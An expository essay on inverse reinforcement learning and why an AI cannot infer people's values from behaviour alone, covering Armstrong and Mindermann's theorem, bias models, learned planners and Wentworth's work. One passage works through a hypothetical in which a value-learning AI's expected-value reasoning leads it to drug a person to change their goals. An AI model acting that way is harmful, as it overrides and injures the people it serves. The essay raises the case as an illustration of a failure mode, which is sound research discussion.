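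Few people are consistently anti-rational, but opposite values can also lead to the same action because of an ordinary difference in belief. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Alice may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from how confident he seems that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and Alice is rational under either. An observer could normally tell which she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by already assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

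The theorem also explains why the human model Q can't come from behaviour alone. To apply Bayes' rule, the AI needs the probability of the observed policy under each candidate reward function:

Pr(π | R) = Σₚ Pr(π | R, p) × Pr(p)

Pr(p) is the probability of planner p before the AI has seen anything, and without it the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

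### What the ambiguity costs

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy, however cautious, is guaranteed to do tolerably well whatever the person values. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy under a given reward function. For any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

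For example, suppose each drink is worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, from serving coffee to someone for whom tea is worth 1 and coffee −1. An AI that copies the person and always serves tea has a regret of 2 if those values are reversed. Choosing by coin toss limits the regret to 1, half the maximum. Without any assumption about the planner, a lifelong record of the person's choices doesn't help the AI guarantee a regret below 1.

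An unlikely explanation can also change what the AI does if the reward would be large enough were it true. Suppose serving someone's ordinary values scores 10, and the AI could instead drug them into pursuing something very easy to achieve. The AI is 99% sure that the drug would override the person's planner and leave their values unchanged, in which case drugging them scores 9.5. It gives a 1% probability to the explanation that a drugged person is still rational and truly wants the easy thing, in which case drugging them scores 100. The expected score of drugging them is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.4, so the AI does it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a small probability.

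### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Infinitely many hypotheses often fit the same data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit in that program halves a hypothesis's probability.

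Their argument starts from the fact that every compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Starting from the policy, a few more instructions are enough to build each of three degenerate pairs, which are general versions of the explanations for the tea drinker:

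- The habit pair has a planner that ignores its input and follows the policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere.
- The rational pair has a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
- The anti-rational pair puts a minus sign in front of both parts of the rational pair.

All three are therefore within a fixed number of bits of the simplest possible pair. The same trick works on the true pair, if the AI ever finds it. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then −p combined with −R predicts the same behaviour as p combined with R, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs, so an account that gets the person's values exactly backwards is about as simple as one that gets them right.

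Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account has to specify how much of each price was a mistake, and the policy doesn't contain that information. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, many people break a standard rule of rational choice. When psychologists asked people which choices were rational, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's values and mistakes would therefore also contain information about whoever wrote it.

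This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the conclusion only partly depends on it. If reasonable accounts are 20 bits longer than the habit pair, the simplicity prior makes them about a million times less likely, and no observed behaviour can change that ratio because both make the same predictions. If reasonable accounts and degenerate ones are equally long, the prior still gives no reason to prefer the reasonable ones.

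One NIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) raised a better objection, noting that the result depends on a constant, the number of bits that the extra instructions take, which could be large. The objection has some force, since ten bits correspond to a factor of about 1,000, and a simplicity prior might favour the true pair over its opposite by that much. But it might equally favour the opposite, because the lengths depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest code, but that person would already need to know which pair that is.

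Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs near the top. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the habit pair, and limiting only the planner's favours the rational one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex doesn't rule out degenerate pairs either, because mixtures of the basic ones can meet that condition. For instance, a mixed pair might describe the tea drinker as acting out of habit on weekdays and rationally pursuing a love of tea at weekends.

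### Ambiguity that more environments can reduce

IRL researchers knew long before this theorem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even for a perfectly rational person. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to each doesn't change which policy is best. The rest comes from seeing the person in too few environments, and economists had already worked out its extent.

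Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when people retire or replace a car. These models assume a rational person whose tastes also respond to influences the observer can't see. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the two fields developed independently and arrived at similar mathematics, including the Boltzmann formula for choices. Rust (2003), in *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models*, restates an earlier theorem that, for any fixed discount rate γ, infinitely many reward functions fit the same choices. If R fits, so does

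R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + k(s) − γ × [average of k over the situations that a may lead to]

where k can be any function that assigns a number to each situation.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to walk to a café. Under R, the walk has a reward of −1 and the café has a reward of 4 one step later. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. If k is 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere, the rewards under R′ are −10 for the walk and 14 for the café, so the trip is worth −10 + 0.9 × 14 = 2.6. The person sets off equally often under both reward functions, even though the dislike of walking is mild under R and intense under R′.

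A change in the environment can separate them. If the path floods on half of all days, and the person knows this but has to set off to find out whether it is flooded that day, the trip is worth −1 + 0.45 × 4 = 0.8 under R and −10 + 0.45 × 14 = −3.7 under R′. Someone with R still tends to go, while someone with R′ tends to stay at home. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards up to a constant. Rust adds that an economist who could run any experiment and change people's beliefs could recover everything in the model.

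This remedy relies on knowing that the person is rational. The tea-hater behaves like the tea-lover in all environments, which Christiano's lookup table already covers.

The economists' results also show how much an observer has to assume even when nobody makes mistakes. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) consider rational people who forecast the future correctly. If the observer assumes a discount rate, a distribution for the unseen influences, and the value of one reference option now and later, exactly one set of values for the other options fits the data. Different assumptions give another set that fits equally well, so choices alone can't distinguish someone who plans ahead from someone who ignores the future.

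In a simple example from Rawat and Rust, the reward is the logarithm of how often a person chooses each action in each situation. This reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly, but it treats everything they do for later benefits as something they enjoy for itself. Economists often avoid such answers by assuming they know the value of one option in each situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly but make wrong predictions about new conditions. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, a better estimation method can't remove the ambiguity, because it is in the model itself.

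An observer's estimate of how strong a preference is also depends on what the observer assumes about mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average performance eventually becomes as good as that of the best fixed strategy. In general, an observer can infer only which action such a learner prefers in each situation. With a Boltzmann learner, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, because the formula assumes that people make a mistake less often when it would lose them more reward. Reward models rely on the same assumption when they turn the share of raters who prefer an answer into a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies but only partly identifies the reward behind people's choices.

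### When the AI knows the bias

Suppose the designers already know that a person discounts the future hyperbolically, as Alice did when she put off her paper. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two problems remain. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. The person, like Alice, divides each reward by 1 + t, where t is the delay before it arrives.

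Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person wants to join and exercise. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home. What they do depends on how they handle this conflict:

| Kind of planner | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to the original plan | Joins and exercises |
| Naive: doesn't foresee the change of mind | Joins, then goes home |
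| Sophisticated: foresees the change of mind | Never joins |

All three people have the same reward function and the same discounting. To say which one makes a mistake, an observer has to decide whether to count their preferences before joining the gym or their preferences once there. Skalse and Abate note that there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

The other problem arises when an AI treats the short-sightedness as a mistake and tries to correct it. Suppose the AI knows that someone gives half weight to anything one step away, and that they keep choosing an activity worth 1 to them in total. The activity's value could be −1 now and 4 one step later, since −1 + 4/2 = 1, or 4 now and −6 one step later, since 4 − 6/2 = 1. To help them act as a more patient person would, with a weight of 0.9 on the next step, the AI should encourage the activity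 in the first case, where it is worth 2.6, and discourage it in the second, where it is worth −1.4.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity affects every reward function, in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, whenever the AI's relative weight on the next step differs from the person's. The AI can't determine what the person would choose without discounting, even if it models their discounting exactly, whereas the earlier problem arose because the system had the wrong discount rate. Offering the person the later part of the activity on its own could help, as new environments do for the economists, provided the AI still has a correct model of how the person plans.

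Choices also don't show how good it is for someone to be in a situation they didn't choose, as in the earlier example of the forced dose of heroin. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that no number of choices, even by perfectly rational people, can show which circumstances are best for them.

### How people interpret one another

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could work out a stranger's language and mind from scratch. Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), imagined an interpreter who can tell which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances, but doesn't know what the sentences mean or what the speaker believes. If the speaker agrees to a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining. It could also mean that the sun is shining, if the speaker is wrong about the weather every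 time. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should choose meanings that make the speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

David Lewis, in a 1974 paper also called *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter even more information than Christiano's lookup table contains. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis still needed principles to infer these from the physical facts. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that they should be reasonable ones to have, given the life he has led.

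These principles serve as Pr(p), the prior over planners. They exclude the anti-rational tea-hater, whose supposed hatred of tea never gives them a reason for anything they do. Davidson thought that an interpreter had to apply charity, because without it they would have no grounds for saying that a creature had beliefs. On that view, the tea-hater is not a serious possibility, and Armstrong and Mindermann's strangest pairs matter less than they seem to.

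That reply is fair for the extreme cases, but it leaves most ordinary ones open. An office worker who takes the lift may like lifts, or may prefer the stairs and give in to habit when tired. Either would be an equally reasonable person, so charity allows both readings, and an AI deciding how to help has to choose between them.

People regularly judge what others value and where they make mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so this agreement must rest on shared normative assumptions as well as a shared preference for simplicity. But one study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question is badly defined than to answer it.

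### What a better predictor can refute

A world model P that predicts people well can still show that a fixed human model Q is wrong, if no reward function that Q allows would produce the behaviour P predicts. For example, the office worker takes the lift on 20% of mornings and 70% of evenings. If Q assumes a constant preference, it predicts 45% all day. After 50 typical mornings and 50 typical evenings, the worker's choices are about 570,000 times as likely under P as under Q.

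This refutation works only because Q did not let the worker's values depend on the time of day. If the designers had allowed that, Q would have matched the record perfectly, and no amount of behaviour would have been evidence against it.

Once P has refuted Q, the AI needs a replacement, and the three explanations already given for the worker's record fit equally well. With β = 1, the worker leans towards the stairs by 1.39 in the morning and towards the lift by 0.85 in the evening. Each explanation accounts for this gap of about 2.2 differently, and they give different advice:

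| Explanation | What the worker really prefers | Influence that is not a value | Better option in the morning | Better option in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes change during the day | Stairs by 1.39, then lift by 0.85 | None | Stairs | Lift |
| Tiredness brings out a habit | Stairs by 1.39 all day | Push of 2.2 towards the lift in the evening | Stairs | Stairs |
| The worker wants to seem fit | Lift by 0.85 all day | Push of 2.2 towards the stairs in the morning | Lift | Lift |

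All three explanations predict exactly what P predicts. Another thousand trips would therefore make the percentages more precise but would not change the odds between the explanations.

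## What extra assumptions or data let values and biases be inferred together?

Any behaviour fits any set of values, yet people work out what others want every day and often get it right. Rohin Shah's essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists this as one of the most perplexing things about the theorem. In the comments, one reader doubted that people can do it. The reader wouldn't expect to be able to tell a business owner who was trying to make a profit from one who was trying to make a loss but always did the opposite. Another replied that the second description would simply be false, citing a strong prior belief that people pursue what they want. A third suggested that people simulate others using their own, similar minds, and so have more trouble with people whose brains work very differently.

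On either account, people rely on assumptions that they don't get from the behaviour itself. These are the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think any observer needs, and some of them can be written as a short program. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues showed people a character in a maze with three gems, locked doors and single-use keys. In one sequence, the character uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without first collecting the other keys, and gets stuck. As soon as it opened the first door, viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem, although they could see it would fail. A Boltzmann model's estimate of the goal shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. A model of someone who plans a few steps ahead and sometimes slips agreed closely with the viewers (a correlation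 of 0.87 over 16 sequences). But it was limited to three possible goals, and the researchers had tuned its settings to the viewers' answers.

### A list of common mistakes

A designer can give the system a list of mistakes that people often make. Evans and colleagues' program infers a person's values together with their beliefs, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, how steeply they discount the future, and how random their choices are.

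Suppose someone sets off for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. They divide the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t, and doughnuts are worth 4 to them. At the start, the shop is two steps away and the café three, so they head for the café only if the café's value divided by 4 is more than 4/3. At the shop door, the café is one step away, so they stop for doughnuts only if the café's value divided by 2 is less than 4. The café must therefore be worth between 5.3 and 8 to them, which is more than the doughnuts they chose. The program reaches the same kind of conclusion, unless it attributes the whole trip to very noisy choice.

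In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three. The program assigns a 59% probability that this person prefers the vegetarian café, whereas a model without this kind of discounting infers a preference for doughnuts. People who judged similar trips also rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

The program treats the total value before discounting as what the person prefers. As in the gym example, the designers chose this definition, and the trips can't confirm it.

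A list of possible biases can also mislead a system if it omits the mistake the person actually made. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

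### Tasks with a known goal

A system can learn about someone's mistakes by watching them pursue a goal it already knows. If it knows that a person wanted coffee on Monday and sees them arrive at the café after closing time, it can infer that they have the hours wrong. It then has less reason to treat a similar walk on Tuesday as evidence that they love walking.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this idea to infer people's false beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. For instance, people tend to underestimate inertia, which matters in the game Lunar Lander. The method assumes that players act almost optimally in the world as they imagine it. It finds the imagined physics that best explains their actions on tasks with known goals, then uses that physics to interpret their actions on new tasks.

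A single task isn't enough, because the system could explain anything a player does by assuming they expect every button to take them straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals. They also try assuming that the player only expects a button to do things that some button really could do. Their method can in principle work without known goals, but they found that this usually makes it too hard to learn the physics the player imagines. In a study with 12 people, the imagined physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. The program could then work out where a player was trying to go and choose the control that would take them there.

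The method attributes every regular error to a false belief, so it would probably misread a player who understands inertia but reacts slowly. It also needs goals that are known for certain, which are rare outside games. When Daniel Filan interviewed Shah about the 2019 paper, he suggested using a trick from economics and paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anybody who maximises expected utility. But the Allais paradox shows that many people don't maximise expected utility when they choose between gambles, so the trick assumes that people don't make one of the mistakes a system might need to learn.

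### Learning the planner from data

To avoid listing mistakes at all, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and returns the probability of each action. Its layers imitate the steps of a standard planning algorithm. Training can adjust the planner alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

All versions assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues implement this by using one network for every task. Shah told Filan that the assumption has no clear formal meaning, because a planner could contain a separate rule for every map and still count as one planner. The assumption helps only because neural networks tend to learn simple rules. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

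That assumption doesn't exclude a planner that always does the worst thing, so each of their two methods adds another:

- The known-rewards method assumes that the system knows what people want in some tasks. It trained the planner on 7,000 such tasks, froze it, and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
- The near-optimal method assumes that people plan fairly well. It first trained the network to copy 7,000 simulated perfect plans. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour of biased people in 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

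The people were simulated, and moved around small grid worlds with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would work, or discounted hyperbolically, with or without foreseeing their own changes of mind. Each kind of person came in two versions, one of which added Boltzmann noise to their choices. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. Averaging their results within each group gives these figures:

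| How the system got its planner | People without noise | People with noise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann formula | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned it with the rewards, starting near perfect planning | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned it with the rewards, from an arbitrary start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

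The last row illustrates the theorem. Without an extra assumption, the method inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the moves of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the near-optimal method. A designer who chose between the methods by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

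Both learning methods beat the Boltzmann formula on average, but the near-optimal method did so mainly by adapting to whether people were noisy. In each group, it was only about one point better than the more suitable of the two fixed assumptions. The known-rewards method had a clearer advantage with noisy people who discounted hyperbolically, scoring about 99% where the Boltzmann assumption scored 74% to 77%. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more overall. One likely reason they didn't is that the known-rewards method didn't start from a network already trained to plan well.

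Using a network lowered accuracy by more than learning the biases raised it. To make the comparison fair, Shah and colleagues also used a network for the two fixed assumptions, but a designer who assumes a fixed rule can calculate its consequences exactly. With people who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. When there was no noise, the exact planner also beat both learning methods on all five biases, even though it didn't account for them. With some of the noisy people, however, its score fell as low as 9%.

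The test was also lenient, because the score depended mostly on finding the most rewarding square, and a biased person who eventually gets there still reveals where it is. Better networks could reduce the loss in performance from approximate planning, so the 2019 comparison is weak evidence of how large that loss would be today. They wouldn't fix the version in the last row, which failed because it lacked an assumption.

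By the time of the interview, Shah no longer expected this line of work to matter much for advanced AI. He mostly agreed with Filan that the Boltzmann formula is a reasonable default, though it probably gives the wrong answer when people's mistakes are systematic. Shah expected a helpful AI to learn mainly from books, surveys and questions, and to spend much less than a fifth of its effort watching people attempt the task.

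### How far ahead people look

Later work has tested a narrower version of the learned planner on real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the number of steps a person looks ahead vary with the situation. They assume that one reward function guides all of the person's choices and that the planning depth comes from a short list, which was 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for a simulated road crossing. The system first learns the reward function together with a separate policy for each depth, then learns how to mix the policies in each situation.

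The data covered 52 people crossing the road and 47 people overtaking on a motorway. On episodes left out of training, the model's top prediction matched the person's action 65% of the time for crossing and 72% for overtaking. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight reached 55% and 63%. A version of the model that kept the mix of depths of foresight constant within each episode reached 62% and 68%, so letting foresight vary from moment to moment helped.

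But a program that copied people, without inferring any reward, predicted their actions better still, at 69% and 79%. Nobody knows these people's true reward functions, so the study can't show that the inferred rewards became more accurate. The inferred rewards correlated fairly strongly with those from the standard method, at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking.

The researchers looked for outside evidence by comparing inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. More anxious people varied their foresight less, but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task scores. These results support the model as a description of behaviour, but give much weaker support for its division of behaviour into values and limited foresight.

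### What people say and how they think

Shah's essay suggests assuming that what people say and do usually points to the same values. This alone doesn't rule out the tea-hater, who may also say they love tea. The essay also offers a stronger assumption, that lying about values is similar to lying about facts. The system can check whether the person tells the truth about where the kettle is, and if they do, it can also believe them about tea.

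In ordinary cases, what people say narrows the possible explanations for their behavior but still leaves more than one. If the office worker says they prefer the stairs, their tastes probably don't change during the day, and the evening lift rides could be a habit. But someone who secretly prefers the lift and wants to seem fit would say the same thing. The system needs a rule for which to trust when speech and action conflict, and Shah knew of no work that had tried to resolve such conflicts.

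Another proposal is to examine the planner itself. Two planners that produce the same choices can work differently inside. A tea-hater would have to work out that coffee is better and then choose tea, and researchers with a good enough theory of the brain might detect that extra step. They might also find that the office worker's evening choices come from habit, but somebody would still have to decide that a habit isn't a value.

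One commenter on the essay wanted to start with the psychology of values and then derive a reward function from it, because a single function describes changing values poorly. The commenter compared values to laws, which people revise when their understanding of the world changes. An AI with a different understanding of the world would need to know how people revise them.

### Learners and imperfect demonstrators

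Some mistakes disappear as people gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. If they then watch only thrillers, a system can't tell whether they dislike comedies or like them just as much. If they instead follow the Boltzmann formula and watch thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the system can use the logarithms of these shares to work out how much they value each kind. With β = 1 and an average value of zero, thrillers are worth 0.83, comedies 0.14 and documentaries −0.96.

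The paper proves that the average error of this estimate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices observed. The proof requires that the system knows β, that the person has tried every option, and that their own estimates approach their true tastes quickly enough, so it doesn't cover a bias that experience never corrects.

Other mistakes differ from person to person, so a system can learn from what several people get right. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the designers to declare how far each person's behaviour may fall short of the best possible. The system then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Suppose drinks are worth between 0 and 1, and the designers declare that a tea drinker's choices fall at most 0.1 short. The system then rules out any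 reward function that puts coffee more than 0.1 above tea, and with it the possibility that the tea drinker hates tea.

The researchers tested the method in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. This shortfall dropped from 0.39 with one person to 0.04 with 20 people. With a standard method fitted to the same data, it dropped only from 0.56 to 0.55, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most people missed most of the shortcuts. In a test with a small language model and five arithmetic tools, each demonstrator knew how to use one tool. The new method rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method.

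All of this depends on the declared limits. A limit that is too strict may make the system discard the true reward function, and one that is too loose rules out very little. The paper suggests treating unknown limits as settings to adjust while monitoring performance, but this requires an independent way to recognise good performance. A reward function that gives everything the same score also passes every limit, because under it nobody can make a mistake. The system therefore needs another rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions, and the paper's rule favours those that put the demonstrators furthest above a policy known, or assumed, to be much worse. Adding demonstrators doesn't help with a mistake that they all make, such as missing the same shortcut.

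### Testing people instead of watching them

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study someone who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail. An observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, but the person notices only half of all successes. To them, the options seem to succeed 40% and 25% of the time. An unbiased person whose options really did succeed 40% and 25% of the time would have the same experiences and make the same choices, so the observer can't tell from any record of choices which person is biased. In simulations, machine-learning classifiers trained to tell the two apart were right 50% of the time.

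Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion depends on what the person already believes. Someone who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes, and may stay with a worse option forever. In one simulation, people with this bias had lost 17 times as much as unbiased people after 1,000 rounds. Because of this persistence, an observer can detect the bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the person gives it up.

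Suppose two people, one unbiased and one with strong confirmation bias, both expect an option to succeed five times in six. After 16 straight failures, the unbiased person expects it to succeed only 23% of the time and will probably choose something else, while the biased person has hardly noticed the failures and keeps choosing it. In simulations, the test separated the two types to the researchers' 90% standard after 16 rounds if the observer could dictate the choices, and after 27 if the observer had to wait for the person to choose the option. Waiting reduced the number of forced failures for unbiased people from 16 to about 10.

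The simulated bias was extreme. Under that test's formula and settings, a biased person at the starting level of confidence notices only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases are harder to detect. The test also doesn't work for someone who notices half of all successes, because they notice failures and give up the option just as anyone else would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

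They don't recommend using the test on real people as it stands. They think researchers should never fabricate results, and sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away. They propose low-stakes tests with consent and counter-evidence the person can check. A real person might also stick with a failing option out of habit, or because they correctly believe it is good.

Interventions give a system evidence that it wouldn't get by watching, but the theorem still applies. It covers Christiano's lookup table, which already includes what the person would do after every possible intervention. The test works because the researchers allowed only two kinds of person and specified how each perceives a failure.

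### The assumption moves up a level

Each of these methods makes part of the human model adjustable and keeps something else fixed. A system that infers values and biases together judges a reward function by averaging over the possible planners, weighting each by its prior probability. Once the designers have chosen the planners and their prior probabilities, the average depends only on the reward function and the actions. The average is therefore a single human model that, like the Boltzmann formula, gives the probability of behaviour for each set of values. The system can learn which planner describes a particular person, but it can't learn that the designers' list of planners or prior probabilities were wrong. The designers could let the system learn the prior probabilities too, but they would then have to choose a fixed rule for learning them.

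In the office worker's case, the relative odds of changing tastes, habit and a wish to seem fit therefore remain as the designers set them. Joint inference keeps all three as possible explanations, which is better than confidently choosing the wrong one.

Even so, there is a good case that this is progress. Armstrong and Mindermann don't despair, because there are many options between assuming noisy rationality and assuming only simplicity. They hope a few minimal assumptions will let a system infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that "people plan fairly well" lets the system discover biases that nobody listed. A system that has learned a bias correctly can also use it to infer values. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person walks away from a hole whichever reward they prefer, so their route doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist risks the hole to reach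 the reward they value more, so their route does reveal it.

In the café example, a small allowance for error can make a large difference. With β = 1, a system that assumes the person has full knowledge reaches odds of about 20 billion to 1 after 20 trips that the person likes walking. If the designers instead allow a 10% chance that the person has the closing time wrong and keeps making the same mistake, the odds can't exceed 10 to 1 however many trips the person makes, because a coffee lover who thinks the café is open goes as often as a walk lover does.

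Now suppose someone tells the person before they set out that the café is closed, and the person stays home. A walk lover would stay home 12% of the time and a coffee lover 73%. After two such evenings, the system with the 10% allowance infers that the person probably wants coffee. A system with a 1% allowance would need three evenings to reach the same conclusion, and the system that assumes full knowledge would need 14.

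## Can the AI's own learned model of people replace the built-in one?

A language model's training text describes more kinds of human error than any designer could list. So designers could delete the fixed human model, Q, and have the AI use its world model, P, to work out what people want.

If someone described the walk to the closed café to a current language model, it would probably answer that the person wanted coffee and had the closing time wrong. Nobody would have to program that interpretation, because the training text is full of remarks about people who forgot something, gave in to temptation or regretted a choice. Such remarks label some actions as mistakes, which a bare record of behaviour does not do. This is the best argument for the proposal. But the developers still have to find this knowledge inside the model and make the AI act on it, and the knowledge has to be accurate.

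### Where are the values in a predictor?

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere. But no part of it is labeled "values", so an AI meant to pursue those values needs a rule for identifying them.

The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often contain a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules soon stop affecting anything at a distance, but its general features help predict other trees. A network with limited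 capacity can't keep track of the molecules, so it uses the summary.

Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way, but later explained that this estimate was mainly about the things people care about and expressed less confidence that values themselves are a natural abstraction.

Even a simple representation of values doesn't automatically become the AI's goal. In Wentworth's scenario, developers train a second system on human feedback and give it access to the predictor, hoping it will use the predictor's representation of values as a convenient way to anticipate the feedback. The feedback has to be accurate enough to indicate people's values, but too noisy for the system to work out how people produce it. Wentworth warns that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He puts the chance of success at 10–20%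 if the simple representation exists, and at about 10% overall.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) adds a difficulty about what the values refer to. People value things as they appear in their own picture of the world, and that picture may be wrong. Suppose someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts this person's picture, it will predict events badly, but if it keeps its own more accurate picture, that picture contains no ghosts whose happiness it could increase. The person's own model of the world is therefore a third model to consider besides P and Q, and the designers can't choose it.

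Replacing the person's picture of the world with their impressions would be worse. Wentworth describes an AI that asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if they happen to see a news photo of a mass grave, and otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that they want such killings kept out of the news. People also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so their choices can't reveal how much they care. This is part of what de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalisation problem, in which an AI sees a small sample of what someone cares about and has to predict the rest.

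The café is a mild case of the same problem. The person is heading for a café they wrongly believe is open. An assistant can still help by suggesting another one, because "café" and "coffee" mean the same to both of them. How often an AI's concepts will match people's is in dispute. In a reply to Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expected noticeable overlap where AIs and people are both just predicting the natural world, but much less where concepts concern what to do.

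Charlie Steiner doubts that values can be separated from the rest of the model. To represent Charlie's desire to go to the gym, an AI that tracks atoms has to describe Charlie as a person with wants and plans. It also has to represent "the gym", and everything else in those plans, as Charlie understands them. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner argues that a complete score for every possible history of the world would be far too large to write down, and that interpreting a usable summary would take most of the AI. On this view, designers shouldn't expect to extract a reward function and hand it to a separate planner, because the AI would have to consult its model of the person throughout.

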